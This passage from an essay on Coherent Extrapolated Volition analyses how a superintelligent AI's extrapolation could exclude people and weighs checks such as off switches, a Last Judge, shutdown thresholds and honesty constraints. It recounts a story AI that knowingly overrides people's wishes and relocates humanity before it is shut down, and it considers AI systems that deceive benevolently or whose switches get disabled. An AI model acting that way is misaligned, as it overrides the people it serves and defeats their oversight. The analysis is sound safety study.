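A majority that couldn't remove people could still make their inclusion worthless. It could keep the 20% in the base but give each of them a billionth of a vote, or convert them until they voted with everyone else. It could also admit so many newcomers that the original people's votes no longer mattered, or replace CEV with a system that consults nobody.

The programmers could block each of these with another clause, but every clause is one more guess, and some would be unfair. Suppose they guaranteed the original eight billion people half of all votes forever. If the population grew to 80 billion, each original person would have nine times the vote of anyone born later. A milder clause could require that nobody on the roster have less voting weight than any other voter. That would stop the majority from reducing the weight of those people's votes without taking anything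 from later generations, but the original people's share of the total vote would still shrink as new voters were added.

Letting people give up their places would leave another gap, because passive people might do so without a thought and Cederborg's heretics would do so to escape punishment. The ban should probably cover a person's own choice to leave as well. That overrides his wishes in a small way, but it means nobody can frighten or bribe him into leaving.

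If everyone's voice has equal weight and no one can resign, a ban on removing people answers most of Yudkowsky's objections about voices. Protecting people, however, requires the programmers to say what the AI may never do. Even "never kill anyone on the roster" could be wrong for someone who is dying in pain and wants help to end it. An exception for people who consent would require deciding whether the consent must come from today's person or the idealised self, who may be the one who thinks the person would be better off dead. A programmer who wrote a rule against killing would be doing what Yudkowsky refused to do. But the rule would protect the sleeping man whose vote still counted after his death, which no rule about voices would do.

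## Which checks on the process could catch the error?

Yudkowsky wouldn't write a rule that protects particular people, but he did plan for the possibility that CEV would go wrong. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he writes. The programmers may halt the AI at any time before they set it irrevocably in motion, but they may not adjust the result to suit themselves. Most of the checks that he and others have proposed also stop the process without requiring anyone to define "human". They might therefore catch an exclusion that no definition had covered, whether people are excluded because they change, give way to their idealised selves or lose a vote, or because of a mistake about what "human" means.

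### Making "stop" louder than "do this"

Under Yudkowsky's early rules on influence, our distant future selves could protect today's cheesecakes but couldn't fill our lives with new ones. He gives no formula for the difference. For example, if each unit of distance halved the force of "do this" but cut the force of "stop" by only a tenth, then at five units "do this" would keep about 3% of its force (0.5⁵) and "stop" would keep about 59% (0.9⁵).

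This check would help against idealised selves who wanted the world arranged for beings like themselves, since they would be asking for something specific and would be far removed from people today. It could also hold back a majority that wanted to expel people, although the majority could phrase its wish as a prohibition, such as "stop counting them". Yudkowsky avoids depending on the wording by asking how much of the future a wish rules out. Preventing one disaster rules out very little, but expelling people rules out every future in which they have a say, so it should need wide agreement.

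But distant selves can choose a future using only vetoes, the kind of influence that the rule makes easy. If ten futures are possible and they veto nine, they have chosen the tenth. To prevent this, the AI would have to judge their vetoes together. The rule also does little about comforts that people reach through a series of short-distance wishes.

Yudkowsky demoted these rules, but he describes something similar in his answers to readers. He says he would accept a procedure that extrapolates until people's medium-distance wishes agree and don't conflict with any long-distance veto, but nothing obliges the programmers to use it.

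### Stopping when the answer is unclear

If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to "fail visibly and safely". The AI might try working things out in a different order, but if that also failed it would have to stop, because he thinks an AI should never force an answer out of a method it has found inadequate. For example, if human moral judgement depended on some power of carbon atoms that no silicon machine could match, the AI would find that it couldn't predict people's judgements, and the project would end early without hurting anyone.

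This check detects confusion, but an AI can exclude people even when there is no confusion to detect. In the ten-person example, dropping six people makes the remaining four look more united. The 80% who want to shut out the other 20% may also know exactly what they want.

The check is more promising for Ruth, whose mind ends up in a data centre. The AI could work out whom it would protect if being human required a body, then whom it would protect if a mind was enough, and stop if the answers differed. The programmers would have to add this comparison, because Yudkowsky's measures of chaos cover what people want, not what words mean. The comparison would fail if the AI had settled on one meaning of "human" without noticing another.

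Yudkowsky says that people can stop the AI before it starts running and be no worse off, which is true if no rival is about to launch something worse. Stopping it later can leave them worse off. For example, six people who had forgotten how to look after themselves during twenty years of the AI's care could die if it shut down overnight, so a late shutdown would have to be slow enough for them to relearn.

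### An escape that depends on objections

Renormalisation also lets the idealised selves choose to have no such AI at all. Yudkowsky describes this option as part of the design, not as an extra commandment. For instance, if the AI predicted that people wouldn't want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them, the process would end.

This check protects people from a result that nearly everyone would hate, and a careless reading of "human" that left Ruth without protection would probably produce one. It doesn't protect them from a result that their idealised selves like. A majority that has voted to exclude a fifth of humanity is unlikely to reject its own decision. And because the AI learns of objections only through the extrapolation, a faulty extrapolation can hide them. If the programmers' code had consulted something other than Fred, his protest would never have reached the AI.

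Living people could instead have the power to shut the AI down. Yudkowsky imagines such a rule in his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), in which a programmer builds an AI to make people happy and gives it 107 precautions. The AI becomes superintelligent in about three hours and decides that men and women can't make each other as happy as specially designed partners could. It creates those partners, moving all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away. It knows that people would have wanted a different program, but its goal gives it no reason to care. One of the precautions makes it shut down once 90% of humanity has asked for its death. When the hero wakes up on Mars and asks it to die, 89.8% have asked. The AI shuts down moments later, but this doesn't undo anything it did.

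The rule works as the programmer wrote it, but too late, because it counts requests that people have already made. The AI could have predicted those requests before it moved anyone. A rule that counted predicted requests would have stopped the AI in time, but the AI would then be consulting a model of people again instead of the people themselves.

A threshold of 90% is also very high. With eight billion people alive, the AI could carry on while seven billion wanted it shut down, and a persecuted fifth of humanity could never stop it on its own. A lower threshold wouldn't help much against gradual change. The AI in the story expects people to be considerably happier within about a week, so opposition would peak straight after a sudden loss. A rule based on percentages also still needs a definition of "human", because the result depends on who is counted. In the ten-person example, the six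 contented people would never ask the AI to stop, so at most 40% would object. If the AI left those six out of the total, the other four would make up 100% and could shut it down alone.

### One person, one answer

The Last Judge is a person who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answers only "proceed" or "stop". Yudkowsky would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. He isn't sure CEV needs a Judge and says setting one up safely would be difficult. But when Christian Rovner worried that CEV could coerce people, the Judge was the main remedy Yudkowsky could offer.

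A Judge who could ask for changes could steer the outcome, so Arbital suggests that the programmers should learn nothing from a refusal except that it happened. For example, the Judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop". This would keep the details secret but also give the Judge a strong reason to say "proceed".

If the Judge refuses a design, the programmers can try another, such as extrapolating the idealised generic human. Yudkowsky would allow at least three attempts, which by his reckoning gives the programmers about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), but he would be extremely reluctant to allow sixteen. According to Arbital, if it takes a dozen attempts, the design that finally passes is probably the first whose remaining flaws are all hidden. If every design had a fatal flaw and the Judge missed it one time in ten, the chance of approving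 a bad design would be 10% with one attempt, 27% with three (1 − 0.9³) and 72% with twelve.

A strict limit of three attempts could leave the project with nothing. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, the LessWrong post that proposes extrapolating only Nobel Prize winners, considers a future of "orgasmium", a state of pure pleasure with nothing else of value in it, and calls this a worst case if the rest of the AI works as planned. The Judge should be able to reject it, but the project ends if all three attempts produce something similar. The post adds that people may be less willing to try again if the programmers have already disrupted the whole world to record everyone's mind. A smaller extrapolation base might give the Judge better results, but it would exclude almost everyone from the start.

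### The view from 1800

Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to a preview of 2000. The abolitionists might have been glad that slavery was gone, but he thinks even most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage and might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. A Judge from 1800 could therefore have prevented the end of slavery out of horror at interracial marriage, one of its better consequences.

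The Judge's horror doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky expects even a very good future to shock someone who arrives without time to adapt gradually, as a Judge would. People from the past would horrify us too; he mentions that setting a cat on fire was popular entertainment in the sixteenth century.

Refusing to look at the result is no safer. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build CEV and are appalled that its result includes no glorious deaths in battle. If they override it, they defeat the purpose of building it. But if they refuse on principle to look, the machine could turn their world into paperclips because of an error they would have noticed at once.

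The Judge could avoid part of this dilemma by asking what happens to particular people, rather than whether the future is horrifying. It could pick 300 living people at random and follow each of them through the prediction. If 1% of humanity met some terrible fate, the chance that the sample would include none of them would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. A sample of 14 would give similar odds of detecting a fate that befell 20%. Strange customs would still upset the Judge, but it could more easily tell them apart from missing people. The prediction would have to run for decades, though, because someone unaffected by the first round may lose their place in the second.

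### Would a contented ruin pass?

One of the 300 might be the man who has let the AI make all his decisions. In the prediction he is warm, healthy and smiling, and says he has never been happier. Yudkowsky's example of a hard case is a future that leaves infants to develop in their own way, where the Judge has to weigh the parents' grief against wise-sounding philosophical arguments. The Judge can at least see people weeping in that future, but nobody is upset in the contented man's world.

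Choosing a tolerant Judge makes the problem worse. Tolerant people have learned to distrust their own disgust at how others live. That habit helps them judge interracial marriage fairly, but here it could lead them to let a ruined future through. A less tolerant Judge would be more likely to stop a ruined future, but also more likely to stop an acceptable one that seemed disgusting, as the year 2000 might have seemed to someone from an earlier century.

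The Judge would learn more by asking whether the man could still change his mind than by asking the AI to predict what he would do without its help. Dependence alone wouldn't show that he was ruined, since a modern city would also collapse without electricity. A monk who has given up his career can explain why and could go back to it. If the contented man could no longer consider his old life and decide against it, even with every encouragement, the Judge would have good reason to say "stop".

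This question resembles the capacities rule, which excluded people with dementia as well as the passive. It is much less dangerous as an alarm, because a person who fails the Judge's test keeps his membership and the AI has to stop. Such an alarm could distinguish some contented populations from ruined ones, but only if the Judge thought to ask and the AI answered honestly.

### A judge who has been extrapolated too

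Yudkowsky's Judge is a living person. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Thomas Cederborg examines a version that gives the off switch to an extrapolated person, but some of his warnings apply to both. The switch might not work. Reckless people might remove it because they are certain their goal is right. Even a sensible team might disable a switch that kept triggering, if they suspected a malfunction and a rival was about to launch something worse.

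In his main example, a safeguard fails even though the switch works. The programmers extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto. Because they have misunderstood what a human mind is, the procedure starts from something that depends on Steve's neurons but isn't Steve. The extrapolated being knows it doesn't come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable about blocking anything humans have begun, and it approves the plan. Giving Steve himself a second switch wouldn't help, because he doesn't see what is wrong with the plan. The AI won't object either, since the faulty procedure defines its goal.

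The being's scruples are invented for the example, but it is more plausible that the judge would share humanity's extrapolated mistake. If the programmers use similar methods to extrapolate the judge and humanity, one false assumption could distort both, and the judge would then approve the error. Requiring the judge to endorse the method that produced it would favour judges who couldn't see the flaw.

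Cederborg doesn't object to having the switch, but he compares it to a seatbelt, which is dangerous to a driver who thinks it makes every crash harmless. A living Judge can't inherit an error from the extrapolation, but may understand much less of the prediction than an extrapolated one would.

### The contributors' veto

Arbital's check on the 90% of "selfish bastards" uses a second extrapolation, this time of the people who contributed to the project:

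1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth. It removes any worry the idealised selves have about the coming check, so that the check can't influence the result.
2. It separately extrapolates the contributors, giving more weight to those who contributed more. It removes any thought that they might do better by forcing a later step.
3. The contributors' extrapolated volition approves or rejects everyone's result, but can't amend it. If it approves, the AI acts on the result.
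4. If it rejects the result, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards every decision process that, given unchecked power, wouldn't care about other people's welfare or bother to find out what they wanted.
5. The contributors' volition approves or rejects this fallback. If it rejects that too, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. If Alice demands a vote for the part of her that would ignore everyone else, the programmers can reply that her own standard allows them to ignore that part.

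The check could stop a cruel majority only if the contributors were among the people who objected. It also offers little protection against errors in idealisation, because both extrapolations use the same method, and an idealised contributor may be as willing as any other idealised person to replace the original. The contributors judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, so a comfortable decline could easily pass.

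The fallback can also exclude living people. If someone's whole extrapolated decision process fails the test in step 4, that person has no influence left, and in Arbital's example this could happen to most of the 90%. Their exclusion would be gentler than most, because everyone still in the base would care about them. But people who aren't cruel could also fail the test. Given unchecked power, the contented man might not bother to find out what anyone wanted. If the AI repeated the procedure after years of comfort, a filter meant to remove tyrants could also remove apathetic people.

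| Check | People change | Idealised selves take over | A majority excludes people | The AI misapplies "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louder "stop" | Rarely helps | Helps | Helps | Rarely helps |
| Stopping when wishes are chaotic | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Only if opinion is confused | If the AI compares meanings |
| Built-in escape | If idealised selves regret it | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | Probably helps |
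| Shutdown at 90% | Rarely helps | If living people suffer openly | Rarely helps | Only if most people object |
| Living Last Judge | If the Judge looks for lost abilities | If the Judge follows individuals | If the Judge follows individuals | If the Judge follows individuals |
| Contributors' veto | Rarely helps | Rarely helps | If contributors object | Only if contributors notice |

The checks are least effective against gradual changes in people, because nearly all the checks depend on somebody objecting. The Judge is more effective than the other checks because the Judge has not yet lived through those changes.

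### Putting off the irreversible step

Another approach is to avoid relying entirely on one extrapolation. Arbital recommends giving a first advanced AI a limited task that would remove the immediate danger from other AI projects. People would agree in advance to try CEV next, and make commitments to ensure that whoever was in charge later followed through. Arbital prefers this order if advanced AI is twenty years away or less.

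An AI with a limited task has no extrapolation base, so no idealised self or extrapolated majority can remove anyone from it. The AI would still have to avoid hurting people while it worked, and its owners would hold great power in the meantime. The delay it provided might also be too short. Cederborg and Chi warn in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that such an AI might not relieve enough of the pressure to hurry. They add that AI assistants that could help people choose a better goal might be impossible to build without accidentally settling part of that goal.

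Living people could also make a series of short-term choices, as one suggestion from an online discussion of CEV proposes. The AI would describe several possible futures for the next five years, people would pick one, and they would choose again five years later. They would be judging futures close to their own lives, and they would see the results of each choice before making the next.

But each choice changes the people who make the next one. If each choice reduced their resemblance to the original population by as much as each of Fred's small steps reduced his, less than half of it would be left after 345 years. If each choice reduced it by 5%, that would take only 70 years. A slower pace therefore delays drift but doesn't prevent it. The AI also decides which futures to offer, and somebody still has to decide who can vote. One precaution would be to let some people decline every change,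 since they would remember life without the comforts and could tell the others what had been lost.

### Limits that no wish can override

Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard that even idealised wishes couldn't override. Under it, an AI declines any task it can't do while remaining accurate, honest and lawful.

Their scheme can't treat honesty as just one good to weigh against others, because an AI that cared only about outcomes would find useful lies. For example, a patient with too much faith in a treatment may stick to it better. They point out that an AI running CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity approved of benevolent deception, while theirs would not. Several of the checks above depend on honesty, because a Last Judge needs a truthful prediction and people choosing among five-year plans need truthful descriptions.

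The constraints give much less guidance on who counts. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" chiefly to mean that rules are predictable and apply to everyone in the same way, and a rule that gave votes only to minds that direct their own lives could meet that standard. They also measure competence by the user's own goal, so an AI that kept a contented man comfortable would count as competent. Their proposal concerns the training of today's AI systems, and they would publish each version of the constraints with reasons so that researchers, regulators and the communities affected could challenge it. The contented man could challenge it too, but he might not want to.
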